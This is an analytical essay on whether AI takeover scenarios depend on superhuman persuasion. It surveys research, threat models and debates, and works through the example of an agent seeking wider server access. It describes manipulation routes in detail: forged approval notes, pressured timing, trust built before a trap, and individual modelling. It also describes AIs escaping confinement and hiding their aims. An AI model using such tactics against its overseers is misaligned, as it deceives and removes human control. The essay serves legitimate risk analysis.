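# Do AI catastrophe scenarios depend on superhuman persuasion?

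## What counts as superhuman persuasion, and how to test whether a scenario needs it

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe include a step in which an AI persuades people to help it, for example by connecting it to the internet, approving a change to its code, doing laboratory work for it or agreeing to keep quiet. Some of these accounts assume that the AI could win over almost anyone it approached, an ability that no person or machine has shown. Accounts that need this ability are weaker than they look, but doubts about superhuman persuasion give little reason to dismiss those that would work equally well with the skill of a good salesperson.

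In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues looked for ways an AI could kill every human. They concluded that it would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on once society had begun to collapse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion only as one of seven capabilities relevant to a loss of human control, and warns that experts disagree about which combination would be enough, and at what level.

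AI companies have not settled the matter either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a plan for tracking dangerous abilities in the company's models, included persuasion among the minimal "tripwires" for any catastrophe that OpenAI could reasonably envision. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), by contrast, has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but it classes this as a risk of misuse by people and leaves it out of the part on AI systems with aims of their own.

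### Scenarios and gatekeepers

A *catastrophe scenario* is a step-by-step account of how AI could lead to mass death or to humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. A *takeover* is a scenario in which AI systems gain control against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. Many takeover stories begin with a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans could also lose control in many ways that do not involve misalignment.

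These distinctions affect how much a scenario depends on persuasion. Vermeer's team asked about the death of every person, which is a far stricter outcome than a takeover. An AI might need human accomplices for one of these outcomes but not the other.

A *gatekeeper* is a person whose agreement an AI needs before it can gain access, resources or freedom of action. One example is a system administrator whose company uses an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to look after its servers. The agent can read the servers' records but cannot change anything, and it asks the administrator for wider access. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) gives granting permissions to an AI agent as an example of a decision that control of AI depends on and that people may well make with advice from an AI.

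### Persuasion, manipulation, payment and threats

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. The agent would be persuading the administrator fairly if it showed, truthfully, that wider access would have halved the length of last month's outages.

*Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. For example, the agent might wait until three in the morning, during an outage, to make its request, and then insist on an answer within five minutes. *Deception*, which means deliberately creating a false belief, is the most common tool of manipulation. The agent might forge a note in which the head of security approves the request.

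Researchers define persuasion, manipulation and deception differently. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, separate deception from persuasion because it takes different skills, namely knowing what the target cannot check and keeping a false story consistent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) found no consensus definition of manipulation. The broad sense of persuasion, which includes manipulation and deception, is the useful one for judging catastrophe scenarios. The servers are equally exposed whether a good argument or a forged note convinced the administrator, and a limit on honest argument alone would still let the scenario rely on fraud.

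Payment and threats don't count as persuasion, even in the broad sense, because they change the administrator's situation. If the agent controls a bank account and offers $50,000 for the access, the administrator may accept without changing their mind about whether the request is wise. If the agent has found embarrassing private messages and threatens to publish them, the administrator may give in while still thinking the request is a terrible idea. In these cases the AI needs money or leverage, and eloquence adds little.

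Persuasion is hard to separate cleanly from trade and threats. *Levels of superpersuasion*, an online essay on how far AI persuasion could go, argues that much of what passes for human persuasiveness is a kind of trade. An employer can offer money and status, and even a mediocre car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car. An AI that can only talk has less to trade. Smith and colleagues note that a threat may work better when it comes with a justification that helps the target rationalise giving in. A false promise of money or a bluff about having private messages is deception, and counts as persuasion. But if the money or messages are real, a scenario that relies on them does not need a persuasive AI, so showing that AI persuasion is weak does not count against it.

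### Four levels of persuasion

"Superhuman persuasion" has at least two meanings, and people arguing about it often switch between them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects examples of both. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. Taken at face value, "superhuman" here means only that AI will persuade better than people do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, has described the human brain as a great place to exploit because nobody understands exactly how it works. His description suggests something more like hacking a computer than winning an argument.

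Four levels keep the meanings apart.

| Level | What the AI can do | The administrator |
|---|---|---|
| No one persuaded against their judgement | Ask, and inform honestly; people agree only when they would want to anyway | Grants access because faster repairs seem worth it |
| Ordinary persuasion | Match a skilled salesperson, lobbyist or fraudster | May agree when tired, hurried or poorly trained |
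| Better-than-expert persuasion | Move people more on average than the best human persuaders do, though many people still resist | Agrees more often, but may well refuse if forewarned |
| Near-irresistible persuasion | Talk almost anyone, even someone forewarned and determined, into almost anything | Agrees, having resolved that morning to refuse |

AI has already reached the third level in at least one setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in typed conversations. They measured the *percentage-point effect*, which is the average shift on a 0–100 scale of agreement compared with people who had a neutral conversation. The AI systems beat every class of human persuader, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points. Among people who started out opposed,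 48% ended up in support after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. So by Altman's standard superhuman persuasion exists, at least in text and on questions of policy. But slightly more than half of the opponents who talked to an AI did not end up in support, and participants only had to move a slider on a screen.

The top level resembles the highest grade in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no society-wide response could cope with persuasion that strong. The objection is sound for the top grade but much weaker for the second of the four grades, which was set at the level of a good op-ed writer.

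*Levels of superpersuasion* describes an even higher level, at which an AI could make a person perform any movement the body is capable of. Near-irresistible persuasion requires less than that, but more than the most charismatic leaders in history seem to have had, since they failed to persuade a great many people. The essay's author would be surprised if AI became more persuasive than such a leader would be if they could speak to huge numbers of people at once, with a tailored message for each.

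That last idea mixes strength with reach, but the four levels measure only strength, which is how likely one person is to give in. An AI of ordinary persuasive skill can still hold a million conversations. OpenAI warned in 2023 that models could produce persuasive material up to their own level of skill at almost no cost.

### The test

To test whether a scenario needs persuasion, we can list every step at which somebody has to agree to something. We then cap the AI's persuasion at a lower level, leave its other abilities alone, and let it look for another way to the same end. The scenario may be unchanged, it may take longer or carry a greater risk of discovery, or it may fail. A scenario's *dependence on persuasion* is how much less likely it becomes when the AI's persuasion is capped at a stated level. The answer has to include the level, because a scenario can still work when persuasion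 is capped at better-than-expert but fail when it is capped at ordinary.

Google's framework is a partial precedent for the dependence test. The company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets its thresholds at the minimal capabilities a model must have to follow them. The dependence test starts with the same exercise, but its result is a matter of degree rather than a yes or no.

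In the administrator example, an agent with near-irresistible persuasion asks once and gets its access. An agent with ordinary persuasion is probably refused, and then it might ask the night shift, look for a flaw in the software, or wait for the company to widen its access for convenience. Under a cap on persuasion, the outcome depends a good deal on what people do after they refuse, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each new administrator has a 10% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the agent, which ends the attempt, and otherwise just refuses. If there are enough administrators to ask, the agent gets its access before anyone reports it in 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05), or two thirds, of cases, and the attempt lasts about seven requests on average. If the chance of a report is 40% instead, the agent succeeds in only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or one fifth, of cases, although it is just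 as persuasive as before.

The test has two possible problems. First, an imaginative writer can rescue any scenario by inventing a new route, so the replacement has to rely on abilities the scenario already grants the AI. Second, the cap on persuasion may be artificial. A machine that can outwit a security team presumably understands people well, and some of that understanding would probably show up in conversation. The test is still valid despite this second problem, because it is meant to establish what a scenario needs, not what an AI will be able to do.

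Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to guess how much a misaligned AI's persuasion would raise the chance of a single decision that undermines human control. The answers averaged roughly 20 to 30 percentage points, with wide disagreement. The effect on a whole scenario is harder to estimate, because a scenario may contain several such decisions and several ways around each of them.

### Adding up the routes

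Doubts about persuasion do different amounts of damage depending on how a scenario's routes fit together. The numbers here are again pure illustration. Suppose an AI has three independent routes to a takeover. One relies on persuasion and has a chance of 0.3 of working. The others, say hacking and paid help, have a chance of 0.2 each. The AI needs only one of them to work, so the chance of a takeover is one minus the chance that all three fail:

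1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.55

Removing the persuasion route, the single route most likely to succeed, lowers the total probability by about a third, to 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36. If a cap only reduces that route's probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the total falls to 0.42.

Now suppose all three routes start with the administrator granting wider access, and only persuasion can make that happen. If the administrator always refuses under the cap, the total chance falls to zero, however good the hacking is. If the administrator instead agrees half the time, and the earlier chances apply after that, the total is half of 0.55, or about 0.28.

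Published accounts disagree about whether persuasion is one possible route to catastrophe or a step in every route. *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, on the website TakeOverBench, presents its story as one of many ways a takeover might happen. Vermeer's four requirements make persuasion a step in every route to extinction, but nothing in Vermeer's argument implies that the persuasion has to be superhuman.

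Real routes are not independent, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own risk categories in 2023. The same AI attempts all of them, so if it plans badly, it will probably fail at each. The same people also defend against all of them, so an administrator who reports a suspicious request may get the agent shut down before it tries anything else. Success on one route can also make others easier, because money from fraud can pay for help or computing power.

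The overlap between routes can change the total considerably. If the three routes tend to succeed in the same circumstances, so that the weaker ones work only where the strongest does, the total is 0.3, and it drops to 0.2 without persuasion. If no two of them could work in the same circumstances, the total is 0.7, and it drops to 0.4 without persuasion. A single figure for how much AI catastrophe "depends on persuasion" would leave out the effect of overlap.

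### Four positions

Views on this question fall roughly into four camps, which the test separates. Sceptics hold that takeover stories assume a persuasive power nobody has shown, and that most of the stories fail without it. Others reply that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, could persuade almost anyone. Some of them cite the AI-box games, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries by text alone to get another to agree to release it. A middle position, which *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* states in its title, is that ordinary persuasion or a little more would be enough if the AI applied it to many people and built on the successes. A fourth group holds that a catastrophe could happen without anyone being persuaded against their judgement, because an AI could break into systems, buy what it wants, or be given control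 by people who find it useful.

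## The sceptical view: takeover stories assume a persuasive power nobody has shown

An AI that runs on servers cannot pour chemicals or build a factory, so takeover stories often have it recruit people. Sceptics complain that the stories rarely explain how, and they have made this complaint about three accounts from 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail, or sincere promises to treat them well once the AIs were in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins, then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky's colleague, described copies of a single AI scientist producing decades' worth of innovation in months.

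Critics say these accounts assume that more thinking speeds up science, that an AI could develop new weapons quickly, and that it could manipulate large groups of people. These assumptions are connected, because the harder the engineering is, the more people the AI would have to persuade. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a secret weapons programme would also need factories, raw materials and specialists.

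Put as an argument, the sceptical case runs like this:

1. To take over, an AI needs help from people who would refuse if they understood what they were helping with.
2. It can get enough of that help only with persuasion far stronger than any human's.
3. Nobody has shown persuasion that strong, and there are good reasons to doubt that it is possible.
4. So takeover is much less likely than the stories suggest.

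Sceptics mostly argue that such persuasion is impossible. They pay far less attention to whether takeover requires it, although their argument fails if it doesn't. If ordinary fraud is enough to get the proteins mixed in Yudkowsky's story, then proving that nobody can be irresistibly persuasive would not refute the story.

### The record of human persuaders

Sceptics can find no clear case of someone winning power again and again in quite different settings, as some people would if political talent worked like talent at chess. Famous politicians mostly rise once or twice, and timing explains a good deal of their success. Hypnosis, which many people think of as close to mind control, works mainly on people who want it to work. Even in sales, skill matters only up to a fairly low bar, beyond which the best predictors of success are finding the right customers and making many attempts.

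Critics of this view can point to historical leaders who persuaded far better than most people, but none of the obvious examples was near-irresistible. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, the American president, has convinced some readers that Johnson had extraordinary political talent. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler got enormous numbers of people to follow their orders, but all three had to fight opponents they could not persuade.

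The demand for repeat performances is a bit unfair, because a politician gets one life and usually one country, and so rarely has the chance to repeat a success. The missing cases are therefore weak evidence that political skill is modest, but they are better evidence that nobody has been irresistibly persuasive, since such a person would not have needed to wait for the right moment. The finding about sales is awkward for the sceptics, because software can search for customers and make attempts far more cheaply than a salesperson can.

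Critics of the takeover stories argue that the conquerors owed their power more to persuasion than to intellect, and that they persuaded through physical presence, oratory and personal feats. It is hard to see how an AI on a screen would inspire the same loyalty. It could work through a human front man, but then it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal.

Defenders of takeover stories answer that many people have ruled by influencing a leader, though they admit that leaders sometimes stop listening to their advisers. They also point to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. A charming AI might win over a group of people like him. That seems a fair answer if the AI needs only a few devoted helpers, but a poor one if it needs an army.

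The critics also asked how an AI would learn to handle people, since humans need years of each other's company to learn this. That objection is much less convincing now. Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can now shift people's views on policy further than elite debaters can.

### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

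Sceptics suspect that persuasion is more like noughts and crosses than chess, in that extra intelligence soon stops helping. A superintelligence would be no better at noughts and crosses than a careful ten-year-old, because perfect play is easy and leads to a draw. Sceptics think persuasion is limited for a different reason, which is that the result depends on so much besides the words, such as the listener's mood, what a friend said yesterday and how hard the listener is trying not to be moved.

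In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, describes a world with little "headroom", meaning room for improvement. People there are not much easier to predict or manipulate than they are now, and schemes can become only slightly more complicated before uncertainty makes them fail. But Grace offers this only as a possibility, and guesses that the headroom in the areas that matter is large. Persuading a reluctant person has features of two of Grace's categories, chaotic systems and contests. Chaotic systems, like the weather, leave little room for skill, while contests leave plenty because it is enough to be better than the opponent.

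The best-known prediction of a ceiling on persuasion is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that both tasks involve a lot of "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcomes are partly random, and that humans are already close to the limit this sets.

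This reasoning claims both that persuasion has a limit and that trained humans are already close to it. Suppose a persuader asks 100 people to do something that would hurt them. Sixty would refuse whatever anyone said and five would agree to anything, so persuasion can affect only the other 35, and a perfect persuader would get 40 agreements. If trained humans already win over 30 of the 35, they get 35 agreements, and a perfect AI would get only five more. If they win over only 10, they get 15, and a perfect AI would get nearly three times as many. Randomness sets the limit at 40 in both cases, but we can't infer from it how close humans are to that limit.

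Critics dispute this point. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast AI progress, accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It argues that someone who had only ever seen their native village would not have predicted persuaders like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Forecasting has a similar history. Around 1985 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the work that identified "superforecasters", a small group who beat the previous best, and later methods of pooling forecasts beat single individuals. An observer in 1980 might well have thought that professional pundits were as good as forecasters could get.

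The reply rebuts the claim that we know humans are near the limit of persuasion, but it does not show that the limit is far away. Reagan won over many more people than a village charmer could, but millions of Americans still voted against him.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, goes further, calling both predictions baseless and saying that events are already falsifying them. That is premature for the forecasting prediction, though it may not hold for much longer. The essay itself cites estimates that language models have passed the median member of the public, remain about 20% behind superforecasters, and might catch up with them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of results from the forecasting platform Metaculus, also puts bots ahead of the public and behind professional forecasters.

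On persuasion, the essay cites an experiment in which a model that had personal details about its opponents usually out-argued humans in debates. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind. In the tests they discuss, people only said what they believed after a conversation or, at most, donated a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. Neither result shows much about whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

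The essay also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots, including that of a fourteen-year-old, and a man whom a chatbot may have encouraged to try to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. These cases at least involve the relevant kind of act. But we cannot know what these people would have done without the chatbot, and there is no trained human persuader to compare it with. So the cases do not refute the prediction, but they do suggest that an average can hide a few people who, at a bad moment, are far easier to persuade than everyone else.

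The more serious problem with the prediction is that it rules out little. An AI that only matched trained humans would still match the best fraudsters, who talk people out of their life savings. The prediction is also limited to persuading people to act against their own interest. An administrator who gives an AI agent wider access to shorten outages doesn't think they are doing that, and if the decision proves disastrous, most of the harm falls on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they are unsure how much to allow for humans' limited patience, which matters because an AI could politely repeat the same request every day for a year.

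Critics of the sceptics give another reason to doubt that persuasion has a single ceiling, which is that addressing a crowd differs from talking to one person. A speaker can exploit only what the audience has in common, while someone in a conversation can use whatever they know about the listener, including where the listener's wishes conflict. For example, an administrator may sincerely believe that security comes before convenience and still approve every convenient exception. An AI that noticed this could present a dangerous request as one more small exception. So even if an AI couldn't sway a nation much further than the best politicians do, it might still sway one administrator further than a colleague could.

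Organisations can also deliberately limit what persuasion can achieve. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues limit forecasters in a similar way, by using salary caps and draft systems to keep teams even and results uncertain. A company that requires two signatures and a day's delay before it widens an AI's access makes eloquence less useful, whatever the limits of persuasion in general.

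### How people resist

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has given the main psychological argument that people are hard to fool. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. Humans constantly rely on communication, so they must have ways to filter it. They compare a claim with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and weigh the speaker's reasons.

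One reply is that these filters developed for human speakers. When a person writes a 600-word answer to a question, the effort suggests that they care, and readers may trust them a little more for it. A language model can produce 600 words with almost no effort. Readers may learn to discount this signal, but how quickly is uncertain. The other reply is that vigilance, in Mercier's own view, includes being open to good reasons and reliable sources. An agent that has given the administrator sound advice two hundred times has earned some trust by the standards meant to protect the administrator. If the next piece of advice is a trap, vigilance may not help much. Mercier's argument therefore counts heavily against scenarios in which an AI can win over anyone in a single conversation, but much less against those in which it is useful for a year first.

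The best field evidence that people resist persuasion comes from election campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes which candidate Americans choose. The average effect was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. Mother Jones reported that their best guess for the effect of television and online advertising was also zero.

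Researchers found that campaigns persuaded voters in two rare circumstances. The first was when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, though it later faded. The second was when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested unusually heavily in finding persuadable voters. In that second case, the average effect was about 1.65 percentage points, and only within the small group the campaign had targeted.

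But targeting sometimes did much better. *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, a briefing for campaigners by the same researchers, describes how Working America, a union-backed group that canvasses voters, used early experiments to find out who was open to persuasion. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. A good argument can therefore move some groups of voters even when the average effect across the electorate is zero.

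The campaign results are strong evidence against the idea that a clever message can sway a whole country, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could persuade a gatekeeper. A voter in a general election usually knows which party they prefer, has heard both sides for months and will soon hear the other side again. An administrator who gets a technical request at work may have no settled opinion about it, and nobody is campaigning for a refusal. The canvassers were also ordinary people having brief conversations, so we can't infer much from their failures about what a better persuader could do with more time.

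The same caution applies to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, which reviews the evidence on generative AI in the 2024 elections and concludes that alarm about it was overblown. Its reasons include that mass persuasion is difficult and that it is hard to reach the intended audience at all. An AI agent that already works for a company does not have trouble reaching its audience, because its gatekeeper reads its messages as part of the job.

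### Clever but distrusted

Grace doubts that being an exceptionally good talker would be enough to give an AI power, because power also comes from money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness. Among humans, intelligence brings fairly modest rewards. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

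Defenders of the takeover stories might answer that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to mean much. Grace anticipates this objection with the example of chess, where the gap between poor and excellent human players is large compared with the gap between random play and amateur play. The example supports the sceptical view, but it does not settle what would happen with minds outside the human range, or with an AI that can run as thousands of copies.

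Grace then imagines AIs that speak very movingly but own nothing, cannot vote and meet suspicion everywhere. In this scenario, people might at any time hand the AIs power out of pity, because the AIs say they are an oppressed minority who suffer. The main safeguard is that everybody knows the AIs want power for pointless ends. This position is more careful than a flat denial of superhuman persuasion, since it allows that AIs might be extremely persuasive and relies on their reputation to limit the effect. But that defence could fail if a misaligned AI hid its aims, because it would then have the reputation of a helpful product. It could also fail if people did not know that an AI was involved, like the person with the beaker in Yudkowsky's story.

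Neither money nor territory would fully make up for a lack of trust, because governments can freeze accounts and blockade territory. Critics of the takeover stories note that Vladimir Putin, who has more power than an AI could easily acquire, still struggles to impose his will on his neighbours. The comparison is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI makes a fortune online and easily turns it into world domination. It applies less to an AI that stays hidden, since governments freeze the accounts of people they have identified.

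### Whether the stories need such power

All of this makes near-irresistible persuasion look doubtful, which supports the third premise. The second premise, that a takeover needs persuasion of that kind, is much weaker, as the accounts the critics chose show. Yudkowsky's AI needs someone to mix proteins without knowing what they are for. A competent fraudster could arrange that with a bribe or a plausible cover story. The story may well be far-fetched, but because of the biology rather than the persuasion. Cotra's story depends mostly on how fast AI could do research. Karnofsky said outright that the danger does not rely on superhuman cognitive powers, and that AIs with roughly human abilities would still be a problem.

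The comparison with Napoleon is also misleading here, because his soldiers needed devotion to risk their lives for him, while a contractor who rents out a server only has to think that the customer is legitimate.

Karnofsky's scenario depends more on persuasion than the others do, because its AIs recruit many allies, some of whom know they are working for AIs. The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to remove obstacles partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If AIs were no more persuasive than humans, the takeovers in these scenarios would be slower and riskier. But human lobbyists already influence bureaucracies, so it is not at all clear that this limit would prevent such takeovers.

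The assumption that takeover requires exceptional persuasion fits best when an AI is in a sealed system, can only send text, and faces guards who know it is dangerous and have resolved to keep it in. An AI only as persuasive as a good salesperson might well fail to get out. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the idea of superintelligence evokes this kind of "galaxy-sized brain in a box". They argue that control becomes much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if concerns about superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Even then, they recommend giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and building in automatic cut-offs. An AI cannot directly persuade any of these safeguards, although people still have to set them up and leave them switched on.

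## The view that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against confining a dangerous AI on the grounds that it could persuade the people in charge of the safeguards not to use them. He presented the argument as a dialogue on a 2002 web page. One speaker proposes keeping the AI in sealed hardware that connects only to its programmers. The other replies that this might hold an AI less clever than a human, but a smarter one would convince the programmers to let it out. The first speaker doesn't see how an AI could make an unwilling person release it just by talking, and the second answers that it "would make you want to let it out".

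The second speaker also thinks that such an AI could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. That would be nearly irresistible persuasion, because the gatekeeper has decided in advance to refuse.

### Humans as insecure systems

Yudkowsky sums up the view in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) by saying that humans "are not secure systems". The phrase comes from computer security, where a system has to withstand attacks that its designers never thought of. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website about AI safety, gives the example of a programmer who invents an encryption scheme, sees that the output looks random, and imagines an attacker glancing at it and giving up. A real attacker would keep looking for a way in. People who trust a sealed computer to contain an AI make a similar mistake. Yudkowsky instead asked what he would do if he were locked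 inside.

The comparison is fair up to a point, but a flaw in a computer system rarely gives an attacker full control. Some flaws let an attacker crash a server or read a single file, and only the worst let them run any program they like. People's falling for fraud shows that they have flaws, but not that any of those flaws would let an AI decide what they do.

Security engineers also deliberately assume the worst. *Rich domain*, a short note on the same theme, advises readers to assume that a smarter intelligence could exploit the tiniest loophole in their reasoning about safety. That rule is sensible for designing AI containment, but it is a poor way to estimate how likely a takeover is, because it assumes the AI has every ability that nobody can rule out.

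### Failing to imagine the argument

Many people say they cannot imagine anything an AI could say that would make them release it. Yudkowsky answers that their failure to think of such an argument so far does not mean that none exists.

A more capable mind would search further, and people might not understand its winning move even if they saw it in advance. *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied the correct design and still not seen why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they didn't know. We also understand human minds poorly, and they are subject to strange effects such as optical illusions, hypnosis and mania. Yudkowsky concludes that we should expect a superintelligence to use human psychology to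 beat us in ways that would look like magic.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats a failure of imagination as proof. It does much less to show that a winning argument exists. Take someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that some series of messages would get them to release the AI, and who then spends five minutes trying to think of one. If such a short search would find a winning argument only 1% of the time when there is one, then after failing they should still put the chance at

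(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5) = 0.497

If the search had an 80% chance of succeeding, its failure would cut the estimate from 50% to 17%. Yudkowsky is right that the failure of a weak search should barely change our estimate, but the argument gives no reason to start with a high one.

People have searched hard for ways to persuade one another, and sceptics point out that no human persuader has been nearly irresistible. This is evidence against the claim that a superintelligence could persuade almost anyone, though it covers only methods humans could think of. In role-played games in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and twice talked a human gatekeeper into releasing him. The results give the claim some support, but he calls them "strictly anecdotal".

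### Social manipulation among other abilities

In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats persuasion as one part of how an AI could take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI do this: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would allow the AI to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted.

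The AI need not start with all six superpowers, because it can use one to gain others. An AI that was very good at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. Presumably, an AI skilled at manipulation could also gain abilities it lacked, since it might get its programmers to improve it or persuade a hacker to work for it. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI may pick up the missing superpowers while improving itself. It then plans in secret, pretends to be nice, escapes if it has to, and finally acts in the open.

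Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it is well beyond the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. For manipulation, that means outdoing all the world's advertisers, diplomats and fraudsters put together. But this standard compares the AI with other persuaders, and doesn't directly measure how hard people are to persuade. If determined people are very hard to persuade, an AI could meet Bostrom's standard and still fail with many of them.

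The list also includes alternatives to persuasion. The AI could escape human control by hacking, and it could use economic productivity to earn money to pay people. A cap on persuasion would make it harder for the AI to win support, but it wouldn't limit the other five abilities. Whether the AI could develop those five without manipulating anyone would depend on how closely its programmers were watching.

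### Modelling one person closely

People who expect a superintelligence to be able to persuade almost anyone usually imagine it learning all it can about a person, building a model that predicts their reactions, trying many approaches on the model, and using the best one. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, an online post, expects AI to discover every person's secrets, fears and desires and work out what would make them give in. But the commenter is thinking mainly of blackmail and bribery, which depend more on leverage or money than on persuasive skill.

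Machine learning offers a partial precedent. As *levels of superpersuasion* notes, someone who knows an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can construct an innocent-looking input that produces a chosen output. If brains work similarly, some sequence of words might trigger a specific response. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they had to insert proteins into the brain and shine light directly on it. An AI that can only exchange text with someone has no such access, and nobody can give it the weights of a human brain.

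The method needs an accurate model of the individual, feedback and time. The model's accuracy matters more than one might expect, because trying more approaches on a bad model helps little. Suppose an AI wants the administrator to widen its access and can choose among many appeals. Their true effects on the administrator's willingness follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 5 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how far, on average, the appeal with the largest predicted effect would actually move the administrator.

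| Appeals tried on the model | Perfect model | Model with random errors of typically 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 points | 5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 24 points | 8 points |

With the poor model, the AI tends to pick an appeal whose strength the model overestimates. Even after a million tries, it does only half as well as it would with a perfect model and a thousand tries. Using a bell curve favors the AI, because it implies that a long enough search will always find a stronger appeal.

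Feedback can make up for some of the unpredictability that leads critics to suspect human behaviour is too chaotic for anyone to steer for long. An AI in a conversation sees each reply and can adjust, so it doesn't have to predict the whole exchange in advance. An AI with millions of users could also learn from them which approaches work. *levels of superpersuasion* doubts that tailoring messages to each individual would work much better than tailoring them to about a hundred standard profiles. If that is right, what the AI had learned from other people would apply well to the administrator, and studying the administrator closely would add little.

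Some of the other limits look harder to get around. Simulating a brain may take more computing power than the AI has. A conversation may also reveal too little about the listener, just as a Windows computer and a Linux computer can show exactly the same screen, even though an attack that works on one will generally fail on the other.

Words may be too weak for some purposes. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself. That seems right, but it is harder to be confident about a year of daily advice. Extra intelligence must stop helping below some message length, since nobody could win over a determined gatekeeper with a single letter of the alphabet, and some requests may fail at any length.

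The simplest way for the method to fail is that the listener closes the laptop, which ends both the feedback and the time.

### Whether being smarter is enough

The strong claim often rests on the inference that an AI smarter than us could persuade us of anything. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, accepts the sceptics' point that greater intelligence is no help against a competent human at noughts and crosses, but replies that this limit holds only while the contest stays on the board. An AI that got onto the internet could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. *Real is rich* lists similar options in a real-world game of chess, where a player could also annoy the opponent, bribe them with candy, drug them or shoot them.

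*Rich domain* calls a domain "rich" if it has too many strategies for us to search and no known rules that firmly limit what a player could achieve. The human brain is certainly rich in this sense. We therefore can't prove that a gatekeeper is safe, though the cleverer side won't necessarily win. Most of the tricks on the chess list require hands or money, which an AI with only a text channel does not have.

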